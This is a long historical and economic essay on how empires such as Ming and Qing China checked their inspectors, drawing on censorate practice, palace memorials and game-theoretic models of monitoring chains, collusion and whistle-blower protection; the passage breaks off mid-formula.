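# How imperial states ended the regress of guarding the guardians

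## The problem of watching the inspectors

Rulers of large empires rarely met the officials who governed for them, and many sent inspectors to watch those officials. In Ming China (1368–1644), the inspector of a province was a junior official of the Censorate, the central body that watched officials. Its members, called censors, could impeach other officials before the emperor. *中国古代监察思想、制度与法律论纲* (Zhang 2017), a survey of Chinese ideas and laws on supervision, describes an early case from 1369, when the dynasty's founder sent the censor Xie Shu to Songjiang, near the mouth of the Yangzi. Xie arrested more than 190 people for concealing rents due to the state and sent them to the capital. Regular tours began in 1377 and became fixed practice in 1403. The touring censors, whom historians call regional inspectors, decided small matters on the spot and reported large ones to the emperor.

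A landowner could bribe an inspector with silver, a family with relatives at court could threaten his career if he wrote an unfavourable report, and a magistrate could mislead him with neat registers and well-briefed witnesses. If he then reported that the province was in good order, ministers in the capital had little evidence to contradict him. If they doubted the report, the obvious remedy was to send a second inspector, who would face the same bribes, threats and deception.

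A monitor is anyone whose task is to observe officials and report on them to a superior. Each monitor seems to need another monitor, with no obvious last one, and this is the regress of monitors. In practice, every chain ends at a person, body or rule that no further monitor watches. This is the last check, and an empire had to choose what it would be.

### Juvenal, Plato and Lord Shang

The phrase usually used for this problem, *quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, comes from a joke about adultery. In *Satire 6*, a long tirade against wives written in the early second century, the Roman poet Juvenal imagines old friends advising a husband to lock his wife indoors under guard. "But who will ward the warders?" Juvenal replies, adding that the wife will start by seducing the guards. In a longer version of the passage, whose authenticity scholars dispute, the guards keep quiet in return for sex.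 "Participation seals their lips," because they cannot report the wife without incriminating themselves.

About five centuries earlier, Plato had given the opposite view to Glaucon in the *Republic*. Socrates remarks that the guardians of the ideal city must not get drunk, since a guardian, of all people, should know where he is, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. The economist Leonid Hurwicz set the two passages side by side in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), and took Glaucon to be expressing a general trust in rulers. A remark about drunkenness is weak evidence for that. Paul Shorey, who translated the dialogue, noted that the Greek stresses what follows from the very meaning of "guardian", and on that reading Glaucon is explaining what the word implies, not how men with power behave. Still, the remark comes in the middle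 of a long account of how to educate guardians, and it reflects a serious hope that the chain can end with a last check who has been chosen and trained well enough. Chinese emperors shared some of that hope. Under the Tang dynasty (618–907), Zhang notes, the emperor himself usually appointed censors, although the Ministry of Personnel proposed candidates for most other posts of such modest rank.

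*Interdicts and Encouragements* argues that appointing more inspectors will not keep officials honest. It is a chapter of the *Book of Lord Shang*, a work on statecraft from before China's first empire that bears the name of Shang Yang, a minister of the fourth century BCE. Rulers appoint assistants and controllers to stop officials from making a profit, the chapter says, but the controllers want a profit too, so they cannot stop anyone. Adding staff does not help, because officials who do the same work and want the same things "belong to one body" and cannot control one another. The chapter recommends connecting people's work while keeping their interests separate. It gives the example of two grooms in one stable, who will cover for each other but could hide nothing if the horses could speak. It closes by advising the ruler to take no account of virtue.

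In a modern statement of the regress, Hurwicz wrote that if wives need guards, and those guards need guards of their own, the series has no end, and "an infinity of guardians is not usually available." Having one guard watch several others reduces the number needed, but each guard may then have too many people to watch. Hurwicz thought the case less hopeless than Juvenal did, partly because some people with power do believe in the rules. Tang officials had already faced the problem of capacity. In the late seventh century, as Zhang recounts, Li Qiao complained to the Empress Wu that her touring commissioners left in the third month and had to report by the end of the eleventh, with between one and two thousand officials to assess in each circuit. They had to assess roughly four to eight officials a day, as well as travel. They also carried 44 articles of instruction and some 30 supplementary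 ones. Li wanted one censor for every ten prefectures and a full year for the work. The empress approved, and divided the realm into twenty circuits. Adding monitors made it possible to assess officials properly, but it also increased the number of people who needed to be monitored.

### Silence, false accusation and collusion

A monitor can fail his superior by silence, false accusation or collusion. Silence is a failure to report wrongdoing, whether from idleness, fear or a bribe. False accusation is a report of wrongdoing that the monitor has not established, whether he invented it or failed to check it. Collusion is a bargain in which he hides or alters a finding in return for a benefit from the person he watches. The categories overlap, since bribed silence is also collusion, but they need different remedies. A heavy penalty for false accusation, for instance, gives a timid monitor another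 reason to keep quiet.

An official could gain influence over his inspector without bribing him. Zhang retells a story from the *Han Feizi*, another early work on statecraft, about a magistrate named Bu Pi. The censor over him was corrupt and had a favourite concubine. Bu Pi sent a young attendant to feign love for her and so learned the censor's secrets. The story ends there, but those secrets would have given Bu Pi leverage over the censor.

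False accusation is the hardest of these failures to judge from outside, because an honest accuser and a malicious one can submit the same document. Around the turn of 1613, a Ming regional inspector, Jing Yangqiao, impeached a fellow censor, Xiong Tingbi, who supervised schools in the region around Nanjing. Xiong had ordered licensed students beaten to death, and Jing alleged that he had done so to please someone else. 城井 (1982), in *明末、地方生員層の活動と党争に関する一試論*, places the affair within the factional struggles of the time because it involved Tang Binyin, a party leader living at home after losing his post in the 1611 personnel review. A minister reading Jing's memorial could take it as one monitor exposing another's crime or as one faction attacking another through the Censorate, and it may well have been both.

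An honest monitor can also pass on a lie. In the 1420s troops at Songpan, on the Sichuan frontier, were due to march to Jiaozhi, in what is now northern Vietnam, and were afraid to go. Geoff Wade, in *Southeast Asia in the Ming Shi-lu*, translates the court annals' entry on what followed. Qian Hong, a battalion commander, told the men that if they reported a rebellion among the local peoples, the command would have to keep them at home to suppress it. They reported one, the garrison urgently forwarded the report to the regional commission, and the march was called off. The truth came out only after the emperor sent an officer of his own guard and a censor to investigate. In March 1428 the court beheaded Qian and banished three others to serve as common soldiers.

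### What distance hid

At Songpan, people believed in an invented war for long enough that a real troop movement was cancelled. Distance gave every lie time to take effect before anyone could check it. *Interdicts and Encouragements* already outlines the problem. Officials make decisions a thousand li (several hundred kilometres) away, their report on the whole year arrives in the twelfth month, and the ruler hears it once. He may doubt some entries, but he cannot tell from them whether the official who wrote them is any good.

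Eighteen centuries later, the Ming court had couriers, seals and extensive paperwork, but it was not much better able to check its inspectors. Wang (2017), in *Dilemmas of Empire*, found that the state's underfunded postal system was slower than the other ways of sending a document. Special messengers were safer but took time. Bringing provincial officials to the capital for review let the court see them in person, but it was very expensive and put the districts they had left at some risk. Ming writers tended to blame such troubles on laziness and greed. Wang argues that the state wanted speed, economy, certainty and ceremonial propriety at once, and that no amount of spending on roads or couriers could have provided all four. An extra check on an inspector gave the court more certainty but used time and money that it also needed elsewhere.

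Distance made each kind of failure harder for the capital to detect. An inspector who kept quiet about abuses sent the same report as one whose province had none. The capital could test an accusation only by questioning witnesses, who lived months away and often under the authority of the accuser or the accused. When an inspector colluded with the official he was inspecting, the two people who knew the facts both gained by hiding them, and the subjects who suffered could not easily reach the capital.

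The court nevertheless relied on the inspector's word because it had no better source. After trouble on the southern frontier in 1609, the Ministry of War asked for a separate memorial from the regional inspector so that the emperor could decide the cases of the officers involved, according to an entry in Wade's translation. But inspectors sometimes took part in the events they reported on. When the ministry asked for recognition of those who had put down a rising in Yunnan in 1531, Wade records that it listed a censor, Mao Fengshao, right after the regional commander. The dispatch claimed that over 940 people had been captured and executed. Nothing suggests that Mao inflated the figure, but an inspector who shared the credit for a victory had little reason to check the count.

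### Six states and five devices

Most of the evidence on how empires handled this problem comes from six settings, three of them Chinese. The Han dynasty (206 BCE to 220 CE) built China's first long-lived bureaucratic empire. Its Emperor Wu divided the country into thirteen inspection circuits and gave the inspectors six articles listing what to look for, chiefly abuses by senior local officials and their dealings with powerful families. According to the historian Charles Hucker, the Ming came to power when the Chinese drove out their Mongol overlords. The dynasty's founder concentrated authority in his own hands to an unusual degree. The Qing (1644–1912), a dynasty of Manchu conquerors, took over much of the Ming apparatus, at first including the regional inspectors. Its emperors added the palace memorial, a confidential report from an official to the emperor that bypassed the ordinary bureaucracy.

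The *Arthashastra* is a Sanskrit treatise on how a king should manage his officials, treasury and spies. Tradition attributes it to Kautilya, a minister of the fourth century BCE, though most scholars now date it some centuries later. It describes a model kingdom, so it is evidence of what a shrewd adviser expected to work, which may be quite different from what any king did.

Peter the Great ruled Russia until 1725 and spent most of his reign at war. He needed money and recruits from an administration that stole both. In 1711 he created the fiscals, state informers who were to uncover crimes by officials.

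Spain governed much of the Americas from the sixteenth century to the early nineteenth through viceroys, governors and high courts. Letters had to cross the Atlantic, so a question to Madrid could easily take a year to answer. At the end of his term, an official faced the residencia, a judicial review of his conduct at which the people he had governed could bring complaints.

Five methods recur across these states. Rulers had inspectors report directly to them, so that no superior could suppress a finding. They kept commissions short and moved inspectors around, so that inspectors left before making friends they would want to protect. They set up rival inspectorates whose members could accuse one another, which matches the *Book of Lord Shang*'s advice about dividing interests. They punished inspectors who made false accusations or kept silent. They also took complaints from the governed.

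### When a device holds up

A device for checking inspectors can produce arrests and still fail, so it needs a stricter test. It should catch dishonest inspectors, not only the dishonest officials below them. It should outlive the ruler who set it up, so it can't depend on an energetic emperor who reads every report, because his heir may not. It should work without a new layer of inspectors above it, since that layer would also need watching. Finally, the fear it causes and the information lost as a result should be bearable, since officials who are frightened enough stop writing down bad news.

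The last of these is the easiest to overlook, because terror does catch people. The Ming founder relied on it heavily in the later 1380s and published casebooks of crimes and punishments as a warning. Tam (2022) studies one of his less familiar casebooks in *明太祖《癉惡錄》的史料價值及書中呈現的明代法制弊病* and finds that he was beginning to question whether the executions taught his subjects anything, and moving towards more moderate penalties.

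That casebook is also typical of the surviving evidence, which is mostly rules and scandals. Rules show what a ruler ordered. Delporte, in *Handbooks and local jurisdiction in Ming China*, notes that the regulations give the ideal of Ming justice, while the magistrates' handbooks come closer to practice. Memorials to the throne reveal many of the shortcomings, but officials often wrote them because some malpractice had angered them, and had less occasion to write about an inspector who did his job. When a ruler published scandals, he also chose which to include. Tam argues that the founder deliberately ignored the rotten state of his prisons, and of the system for carrying out sentences of exile and penal labour, because admitting it would have made his threats less frightening.

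Even accurate inspection figures can mislead. Zhang reports that a Tang inspection of the whole realm in 646 led to twenty promotions, seven executions and several hundred sentences of exile or dismissal, and credits the inspectors' rules with an important part in the dynasty's golden age. The figures are not enough to support that claim, because they leave out guilty officials whom the inspectors missed or agreed to overlook, and do not show whether any of the seven people executed were innocent. A rise in such numbers could mean more corruption, better detection or a crueller emperor. For most of these states, nobody can now work out how often inspectors on routine tours told the truth.

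## What theory says can end a chain of monitors

Economists have approached the problem by asking what an inspector who cares only about his own gain would do under given rewards and penalties, without relying on historical records. In the lecture that quotes Juvenal and Plato, Hurwicz began by separating the rules of an institution from everything people can do. The rules set out the legal strategies open to each person and the outcome that should follow from them. People can also lie, steal and take bribes, which Hurwicz called illegal strategies, and the "true game" includes both the legal and the illegal ones.

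Hurwicz argued that rules which produce a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only his own behaviour, enforce themselves only if people confine themselves to legal moves. Some economists leave out this condition. An accurate report might be a Ming inspector's best legal choice, but he might still do much better by selling a false one. For Hurwicz, enforcement succeeds when illegal strategies are less attractive than legal ones in the "true game", which includes both. A strict test would require this to hold whatever everyone else does, but he thought that too demanding, because a person who normally obeys the law may see no advantage in it when everyone around him is breaking it.

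Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, proposed a weaker test, under which rules are enforceable if each person does best by obeying them when he expects everyone else to obey. A society can sustain many different sets of rules, and culture and tradition help determine which one it gets. An inspectorate whose members expect their colleagues to take bribes may stay corrupt under the same written penalties that keep another honest.

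### Ways out of the regress

Hurwicz thought that several things could stop the series of guards from becoming infinite. The simplest, and perhaps the least important, is a physical device that needs no guard. He mentioned car parks where spikes slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit, and peoples in what is now Washington State who punished offenders by leaving them on an island without a boat. Such devices restrain a person's movements, but an emperor's difficulty was knowing whether reports from provinces he had never seen were true.

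Hurwicz placed more weight on intervenors, guardians whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who also have the power, money, charm or standing to restrain others. They need both qualities, since an honest junior censor whom nobody fears cannot discipline a governor. Hurwicz read Glaucon as assuming that all guardians were intervenors, but he himself assumed only that some were: "maybe they are rare, but not non-existent." He added that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among such people. This is difficult because a corrupt candidate has every reason to pose as an honest one.

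Voters can end the chain without being especially virtuous. Suppose the police and their supervisors are both corrupt, but the supervisors are elected. Citizens who suffer from the corruption can vote the supervisors out, which gives the supervisors a selfish reason to make the police behave.

An emperor's subjects had no vote, but they could withhold their cooperation. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky model a community in which ordinary producers choose how much to contribute to a common benefit. Enforcers can punish those who contribute too little, though doing so leaves the enforcers somewhat worse off. If an enforcer fails to punish an offender, all the producers stop cooperating, and the enforcer loses his own share of the benefit. When punishment is effective enough, the best arrangement is for enforcers to deal with ordinary offenders and for producers to stop cooperating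 only if an enforcer fails to punish. If producers also withdrew after every ordinary offence, enforcers would have less future cooperation to protect and would put less effort into punishing. In a hierarchy, only the top rank needs to face this threat, because higher enforcers can discipline lower ones. The simplest version of the model assumes that everyone sees everything that happens. Some of its results still hold when people see less, but peasants in one province could hardly react to what an inspector had concealed in another.

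Hurwicz pointed to ambition as a motive for officials whom no voter can remove. He described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who did the same with theirs. Higher judicial officials, none of them elected, set up a sting that led to arrests and prosecutions. The sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame, so Hurwicz saw no need to assume that they were unusually honest. A sting produces its own evidence, since the people who stage the offence know what happened. Planted violations, which the economist David Rahman later proposed as a way to test monitors, have the same advantage. But an inspector on tour seldom had proof of that kind, and if his superior promoted him for making accusations, he had a reason to invent them.

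Hurwicz also suggested closing the chain into a ring. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3, so three people are enough to leave no one unwatched. Hurwicz said that the ring succeeds if watching someone is enough to make him truthful, but that assumes much of the problem is already solved. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objected that the ring is open to collusion, partly because each guard has indirect control over his own monitor. If guard 2 catches guard 1 stealing, guard 1 can threaten guard 3, who can then threaten guard 2. The three could also split the treasure without anyone outside the ring knowing.

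### The price of a monitor's silence

Strulovici therefore studied a straight chain, in which each monitor answers to a new person over whom he has no power. The official at the bottom might commit a crime. Monitor 1 can investigate him at a cost c or do nothing. If monitor 1 investigates a guilty official, he finds proof with probability λ (lambda). Monitor 1 then announces either that the official is guilty or that he found nothing.

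If monitor 1 announces that he found nothing, the matter ends. If he makes an accusation, monitor 2 can investigate whether he had proof. If monitor 2 declares that he had none, monitor 3 can investigate monitor 2, and so on without end. An accusation made without proof is wrongful even if the accused is guilty. Each monitor who accuses the one below him collects a reward, and the accused pays a fine.

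A monitor who has found proof can also sell his silence. Suppose that monitor n has caught monitor n−1 making a wrongful accusation. Let R(n) be the reward he would collect for reporting it and P(n−1) the fine on the man he has caught. Reporting carries a risk, because the next monitor up may wrongly accuse him in turn. Let α(n+1) be the probability of that, and P(n) the fine he would then pay. If he reports, the two men together can expect to gain

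R(n) − α(n+1)P(n) − P(n−1).

If he hides the discovery, the chain stops and their joint gain is zero, since any bribe only moves money from one to the other. Whenever the sum above is negative, some bribe leaves both men better off than a report would. The superior can prevent the bargain only if

R(n) ≥ P(n−1) + α(n+1)P(n).

Suppose a man who has been caught faces a fine of 8, and the monitor who caught him would receive a reward of 6 for reporting him and runs no risk of being wrongly accused by the next monitor. Any bribe between 6 and 8 suits both of them, so the reward has to rise to at least 8 to prevent one. If there is also a 10% chance that the next monitor will wrongly accuse the one who reports, at a fine of 20, reporting carries an expected loss of 2 and the reward has to be at least 10. If the reward is too low, monitors take bribes to hide everything they truly discover, and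 the only accusations from that level that reach the public are false.

The bargain may be harder to make in practice than in the model, where neighbours can agree on any deal that benefits both and both will keep to it. A magistrate who paid an inspector had no court to enforce the deal, and had to trust the inspector not to take the silver and report him anyway. Strulovici also noted that using two or more monitors at each level might make collusion harder, although the monitors would then have to agree on a finding.

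### Why the rewards must keep rising

A reward large enough to stop a monitor from selling his silence also tempts him to accuse people without investigating. Suppose the reward is 10, and a monitor who accuses blindly has an even chance of paying a fine later. The fine must be at least 20 to deter him. But a man who faces a fine of 20 will pay up to 20 for silence, so the monitor above him needs a reward of at least 20. The fine for blind accusation at that level must then rise to 40, and the rewards continue to double with each level.

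Strulovici proved that some such escalation is unavoidable. The theorem assumes that monitors have no ethical motives, that investigations sometimes miss the guilty (λ is below 1) and that rewards have an upper limit. Under those conditions, no monitor in an endless chain investigates and reports truthfully in any collusion-free equilibrium.

The proof works by finding the slowest rate at which the rewards could grow. Let R̄ be the highest reward that the state can pay. A monitor will bear the cost of an honest investigation only if the next monitor is likely enough to check him honestly, and that probability must be at least c/R̄. An honest check still misses a blind accusation with probability 1−λ. Even if the next monitor makes an accusation every time he does not check honestly, the chance that a blind accuser pays the fine is at most λ(c/R̄) + 1 − c/R̄. To deter him, the fine must be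 at least his reward divided by that chance. The next monitor's reward must at least match the fine, so each reward is at least G times the one before it, where

G = 1 / (λ(c/R̄) + 1 − c/R̄).

If an investigation costs 1, the highest possible reward is 10, and an investigation exposes a guilty man half the time, the denominator is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.9, or 0.95. G is then about 1.053, so rewards must grow by at least 5.3% per level. Starting from 1, the smallest reward that could cover the cost of an investigation, rewards exceed the maximum of 10 after about 45 levels.

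No empire had 45 layers of inspectors, but shorter chains can fail too, because that figure assumes the slowest growth in rewards that the proof allows. If rewards double at each level, a reward of 1 passes 10 after four levels. A richer state can sustain a longer chain, but not an endless one. If the ceiling is 100, the minimum growth falls to about 0.5% a level, and the reward still passes the ceiling after about 920 levels. Rewards can stay the same from level to level only if detection is perfect, since G equals 1 when λ equals 1.

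In the basic model, a monitor who reports nothing faces no further scrutiny, even if he was idle. Strulovici also sketched a version in which the next monitor can investigate a monitor who stays silent. In that version, penalties have to grow without limit along some path if the probability that an investigation exposes a wrongful accusation and the probability that it exposes idleness or hidden evidence add up to less than 1. A ruler who already executes dishonest inspectors has little room to raise the penalty.

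### A short chain with a different kind of monitor at the end

The theorem concerns endless chains of people who all have the same selfish motives. Cutting such a chain short does not help if the last person is as selfish as the rest. Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, illustrates this with a doping test that uses two blood samples. The agency with the second sample runs the last test, so nobody can contradict it if it reports whatever suits it or skips the test to save money. The agency with the first sample knows that its superiors will compare its report with a finding unrelated to the athlete's blood, so it gains nothing by testing honestly either.

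The effect reverses if the last monitor wants the truth. If everyone knows that a truthful investigator will report in round N, a superior can use that report to reward or punish everyone who came before. Strulovici notes that the investigator need not be certain to behave ethically. If he does so with probability p, rewards and penalties of the order of 1/p can still discipline the earlier monitors, so a one-in-ten chance of honesty requires stakes roughly ten times as high. This depends on what the earlier monitors believe. If everyone thinks an honest minister is corrupt, he disciplines nobody, because nobody treats his findings as evidence.

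A short chain also keeps the rewards affordable. In the doubling example, a state with two layers of inspectors below an honest minister would have to pay 10 at the first layer and 20 at the second. The minister would not sell his silence at any price, so the rewards could stop at the second layer. Each further layer of selfish inspectors would double the top reward.

The last monitor must also have something left to examine. In the 2020 paper, investigators look into the same fact one after another, and each discovery may use up a piece of evidence. If the supply has any fixed limit, even 1,000 pieces, no selfish investigator learns anything, not even the first. The person who might use the last piece has no reason to be honest, which removes the reason for the person before him, and so on back to the first. When the same evidence can be examined repeatedly, suitable rewards can make selfish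 investigators truthful. The superior pays investigators when later findings confirm their reports, and pays more if those reports were surprising when they were made. By that reasoning, land fraud should have been easier to police than bribery, because a second inspector could measure a field again, while the only witness to a bribe might have died or become too afraid to testify.

### The owner as last monitor

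The last monitor may have a selfish reason to want the truth. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave the classic version of this idea in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), a paper on why firms exist. When two men load cargo into a truck together, the total weight does not show how hard each of them worked, so both are tempted to slack. A specialist can watch them, but he may slack too. Alchian and Demsetz's answer was to let the monitor keep whatever is left after everyone else has been paid, so that his own income falls if he watches carelessly. He can also hire and dismiss members of the team and sell his position, which in effect makes him the owner of the firm.

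An emperor looks like an owner of this kind. He could dismiss almost anyone, and he had first claim on the revenue left after the state paid its officials and soldiers. He lost money when a magistrate hid taxes, so unlike a salaried censor, he had a financial interest in accurate reports.

But an owner can also increase what is left over by cheating the people who work for him. Miller and Hammond (1994) argue in *Why Politics is More Fundamental Than Economics* that this is a general problem with schemes that give people efficient incentives. Such schemes leave a surplus, and whoever owns it can enlarge it by distorting the scheme, so his promise not to distort the scheme is not credible.

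Myerson applies this to a ruler, using a rule that the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler published in 1974. To keep an official honest, the future reward he would lose if caught must be worth at least his profit from abusing his power divided by the probability of detection. If he could steal 100 ounces of silver with a one-in-four chance of discovery, the reward must be worth at least 400 ounces. The ruler can recover the cost by charging for the appointment, or by taking a deposit that he returns when the official retires with a clean record. But a ruler who sells offices has a motive to convict honest officials and sell their posts again.

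Myerson's own model shows how hard it is to remove that motive. A ruler cannot see whether a distant governor is corrupt, but he can see crises in the province, which corruption makes more frequent. He promises the governor a balance of future rewards and reduces it after each crisis. If corruption would bring the governor 10 a year and raise the expected number of crises from one a year to three, each crisis must reduce his balance by 5, so that the two extra crises cancel the gain. But a governor with little left to lose may rebel, so after each deduction the balance must still be large enough to cover the next one without falling below the value of a rebellion. If a crisis would leave it smaller than that, the ruler summons the governor to court, where he cannot rebel, and a lottery decides whether he is dismissed or reinstated. Suppose that a rebellion is worth 20 to the governor, so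 that his balance must stay at 25 or more, and that it stands at 27 when a crisis comes. A plain deduction would leave him with 22. The optimal plan instead gives him an 88% chance of reinstatement with a balance of 25 and a 12% chance of losing everything, which also leaves him with 22 on average.

The ruler, however, would rather dismiss him every time and sell the post. Someone has to make sure the ruler runs the lottery fairly, and Myerson gives that task to the other high officials. They can see how the ruler treats their colleague, and if they stop trusting his promises, they will steal or rebel. On this account, a ruler needs a court or council that hears the cases against its members.

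This brings back a circle of mutual monitoring, but its members hear the same evidence together and all stand to lose if trust breaks down, so it has a better chance of working than Hurwicz's ring of three guards. It protects officials against an unjust ruler, which makes his promises of reward believable. But it gives officials much less reason to object if they and the ruler agree to overlook thefts from the peasantry.

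An emperor might even prefer weak monitoring. Ma and Rubin (2019), in *The Paradox of Power*, use evidence from imperial China to explain why absolute rulers often collected so little tax. In their account, the emperor cannot credibly promise not to prey on his tax collectors, so he may do best to pay them low wages, demand low taxes and let them keep extra levies that nobody monitors. If that is right, some of the corruption that inspectors failed to report was part of an arrangement that suited the emperor.

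An emperor might also want things other than revenue. He could sacrifice some of it for a minister who flattered him, or use a doubtful accusation to take revenge on someone he disliked. He might want quiet, since a report of famine or abuse obliged him to act. Even the Ming founder, an active ruler, deliberately ignored the state of his prisons. A firm's owner who indulged himself like this would lose business to competitors, or could sell to someone more attentive. But an emperor could not sell the throne, and the rebels, invaders and relatives who competed with him might take decades to remove him.

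## Inspectors who reported straight to the ruler

When an inspector's report passed through a prefect, a governor and a minister on its way to the emperor, each of them could soften, delay or lose it, and any of them might be its subject. Chinese rulers therefore allowed certain people to write to the throne without going through their superiors. If the ruler alone received a report, he alone judged whether it was true and whether to act on it. That made him the last check in the chain of monitors, and his motives were mixed, as an owner's are.

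### The censor's sealed memorial

Censors had the oldest right of this kind. In *Heard on the Wind*, a study of the Qing Censorate, Guy (2021) explains that rulers preferred fairly young, low-ranking censors because they feared that older men would care more about their positions than their principles. The Qing had 44 investigating censors, and each could take up any matter, wherever it happened.

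A censor impeached someone by sending the emperor a sealed memorial that set out the facts and asked for an order. The law forbade the censor to investigate the case without permission. The emperor first decided how serious the charge was, and chose one of three set formulas to tell his officials how severe a punishment to consider. He could then appoint a committee, usually of three people in a serious case, to travel to the place and establish the facts. When the committee reported, he decided whether it had proved guilt. If so, he asked the Ministry of Punishments to propose a criminal penalty, or the Ministry of Personnel to propose a fine, demotion or dismissal. The ministries only advised him, and he often reduced the penalty as a mark of grace.

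Other people investigated a censor's accusations, so a censor with a grudge could not easily fabricate evidence. But no rule protected him from counter-accusations by the people he named, and the emperor could dismiss him, though this was frowned upon.

The memorial also had to reach the capital unopened. In the Ming postal system, as Wang describes it, hundreds of postmen handled a document that crossed several provinces. By the early sixteenth century provincial officials seem to have given each memorial to a single messenger instead, and often named him in its closing sentence. But in 1624 robbers near the border of Yunnan and Guangxi attacked a messenger and took a box of memorials, his clothes and his horse.

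### Five thousand officials at the New Year

The Ming court also tried to do without documents by bringing officials to the capital. In 1396 the dynasty's founder ordered officials from the provinces to attend a New Year audience every three years. Each county, prefecture and provincial office had to send its head, a senior member of staff and a clerk. Wang estimates that full attendance would have been nearly 5,000 people; 4,076 came in 1529.

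The court also used the ceremonial audience to evaluate officials. The number dismissed or demoted in a single evaluation ranged from a few hundred in the dynasty's first century to more than 4,000 in the mid-sixteenth century. According to a manual from later in that century, the Ministry of Personnel interviewed the visitors between the second and ninth days of the year. On that schedule, it would have had to see about 500 people a day in 1529. The ministry also evaluated officials who had stayed at home, but it relied on their visiting superiors for information, so only those who made the journey bypassed the middle ranks. Wang adds that the process was open to corruption and went easier on senior men.

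Attending an audience also took a long time. Yang Dezhou, a county magistrate from Fujian on the south-east coast, spent nearly two months on the road in each direction to attend the audience of 1634 and was away from his county for six months. Most other magistrates were away at the same time.

Governors and regional inspectors could ask the court to excuse their subordinates because of war or famine. Nine provinces asked before the audience of 1481, and an official in the capital complained that many of them had no real emergency. In 1615 the court excused 203 heads of offices, about 13% of the total, including 104 in Shandong. These requests weakened the audience as a check on officials, since a regional inspector with something to hide could use one to keep home a magistrate who might expose him. Dishonest officials also had three years' notice of each audience. From the 1620s the court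 excused officials more freely and collected the money meant for their travel, which brought in between 9,000 and 40,000 ounces of silver in an audience year. In 1639, with the dynasty close to collapse, an official named Zou Shikai protested that the practice would make the emperor look greedy for tiny gains. Wang thinks the ceremony lasted so long mainly because of its symbolic weight.

### The route of a palace memorial

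The Qing emperors found a way to hear privately from distant officials without moving them. They had some precedent in the secret memorials that, according to *The Inner Court Routes in Document Administration* (Ma, 2025), officials were already sending under the last Ming emperor. These memorials bypassed the office that reviewed ordinary ones, and nobody circulated copies of them. *The Manchu-Language Archives of the Qing Dynasty* (Elliott, 2001) traces the Qing palace memorial to private letters between the Kangxi emperor, who reigned from 1661 to 1722, and a few Manchu officials in the 1670s and 1680s.

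One of these officials was Anjuhū, the general in command at Mukden in Manchuria. In October 1679 the emperor secretly asked him whether the region had metal ores worth mining. The emperor also mentioned that he could not write a reply on the general's previous letter and send it back, because it had no seal. He had dropped this objection by January 1680, when Anjuhū wrote about the administration of Manchu troops and the palace returned his letter with instructions written on the back. The son of a palace bondservant, a hereditary servant of the imperial household, was to carry it to Mukden with an edict that the general was to open himself.

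The procedure soon became standard. At first only a small circle of Manchu officials were allowed to write. After 1693 the emperor extended permission to bondservants, some of his sons and Chinese who belonged to the Manchu military organisation, and about ten years later to ordinary Chinese officials. The writer had to draft the letter himself, without a secretary. He put it in a locked wooden box or a glued envelope sealed with wax, and gave it to a private courier, usually one of his own bondservants. The courier took it to an office at the entrance to the inner palace, while ordinary memorials went to a different office outside the Forbidden City. The emperor read the letter and wrote his comments on it in red ink, sometimes a long reply and sometimes only "Acknowledged". He then sent it back to the writer, who had the question and the answer on one sheet.

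For decades the writers kept these sheets, many of which disappeared. In December 1722, two weeks after taking the throne, the Yongzheng emperor ordered officials to return them all to the palace at the end of each year. The palace then had a record of what its correspondents had reported and what the emperor had told them to do. Elliott thinks one can speak of a palace memorial system only from this point.

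Separate correspondents also let the emperor check one account against another without appointing an inspector above them. Two bondservants in the provinces, Li Xu and Cao Yin, added news of weather and prices to their formal greetings. Such facts were easy to compare. A man who invented a good harvest risked contradiction from a neighbour, and he could not find out whether the neighbour was also writing. While the emperor toured the south in early 1689, the grand secretary Isangga sent him at least eleven letters from Beijing, and the governor of Shandong, Foron, seems to have begun writing at about the same time.

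The comparison fails if all the correspondents want to please the emperor, because their flattering letters will agree. Isangga's first letter from that tour said that the people of Shandong thought the emperor greater than the sage kings of antiquity, and that the lantern festival had passed without fire or theft. Other correspondents did send bad news. The National Palace Museum's *The Methods of Gift-Giving* describes 52 secret memorials that the minister Wang Hongxu wrote between 1705 and 1721, in which he reported bribery, embezzlement and officials who covered up for one another.

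A single ruler could read only a limited number of reports. About 10,000 palace memorials survive from the Kangxi emperor's 61-year reign, although the true number was higher, and 33,000 survive from the Yongzheng emperor's thirteen years. The Yongzheng emperor therefore received about seven a day, on top of the ordinary memorials, and each might need a considered answer in his own hand. The number of correspondents also grew, which gave the emperor more accounts to compare but less time to compare them. In the main archive catalogues, the Manchu memorials filed by author come from 91 people for the Kangxi reign and 271 for the Yongzheng reign.

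Ma describes how palace memorials were taking over from ordinary ones as the main way of reporting on affairs of state around the time the Qianlong emperor succeeded in 1735. The emperor needed staff to cope with the volume, and the Grand Council, which had grown up in the 1720s to handle urgent and confidential business, eventually managed the memorials' transmission and copied them all. Elliott notes that they became much less private under Qianlong. A provincial official who wanted to accuse someone powerful now had to assume that several people in the capital would see the letter.

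### Why the accused must not learn who wrote

A locked box protects a letter on the road, but not its writer once the emperor acts. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models this problem with a ruler, an official who may be corrupt, and an informant who knows whether he is. The ruler first commits to intervening with probability σ₁ if the informant reports corruption and σ₀ if the informant reports that all is well. The official then decides whether to be corrupt and threatens to harm the informant if the ruler intervenes. After that, the informant makes a report, which the official never sees. He sees only whether the ruler intervenes.

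Suppose the ruler acts on every accusation and never acts without one, so that σ₁ is 1 and σ₀ is 0. This would be the best policy if informants always told the truth, but under it every intervention proves to the official that the informant talked. The official can therefore threaten severe retaliation for any accusation. The informant then keeps quiet, the ruler does nothing, and the official never bears the burden of carrying out the threat.

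The ruler can make the threat expensive by sometimes intervening after a favourable report. The official must then either punish an informant who did as he was told, which is costly, or give up threats. In one numerical illustration, corruption earns the official 5, an intervention costs him 10 if he is corrupt, and each unit of harm he inflicts on the informant costs him another 20. The informant gains 4 if the ruler intervenes after a true accusation, and 1 if the ruler intervenes after he has falsely denied the corruption. To keep him quiet, the official must threaten harm of at least

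(4σ₁ − σ₀) / (σ₁ − σ₀).

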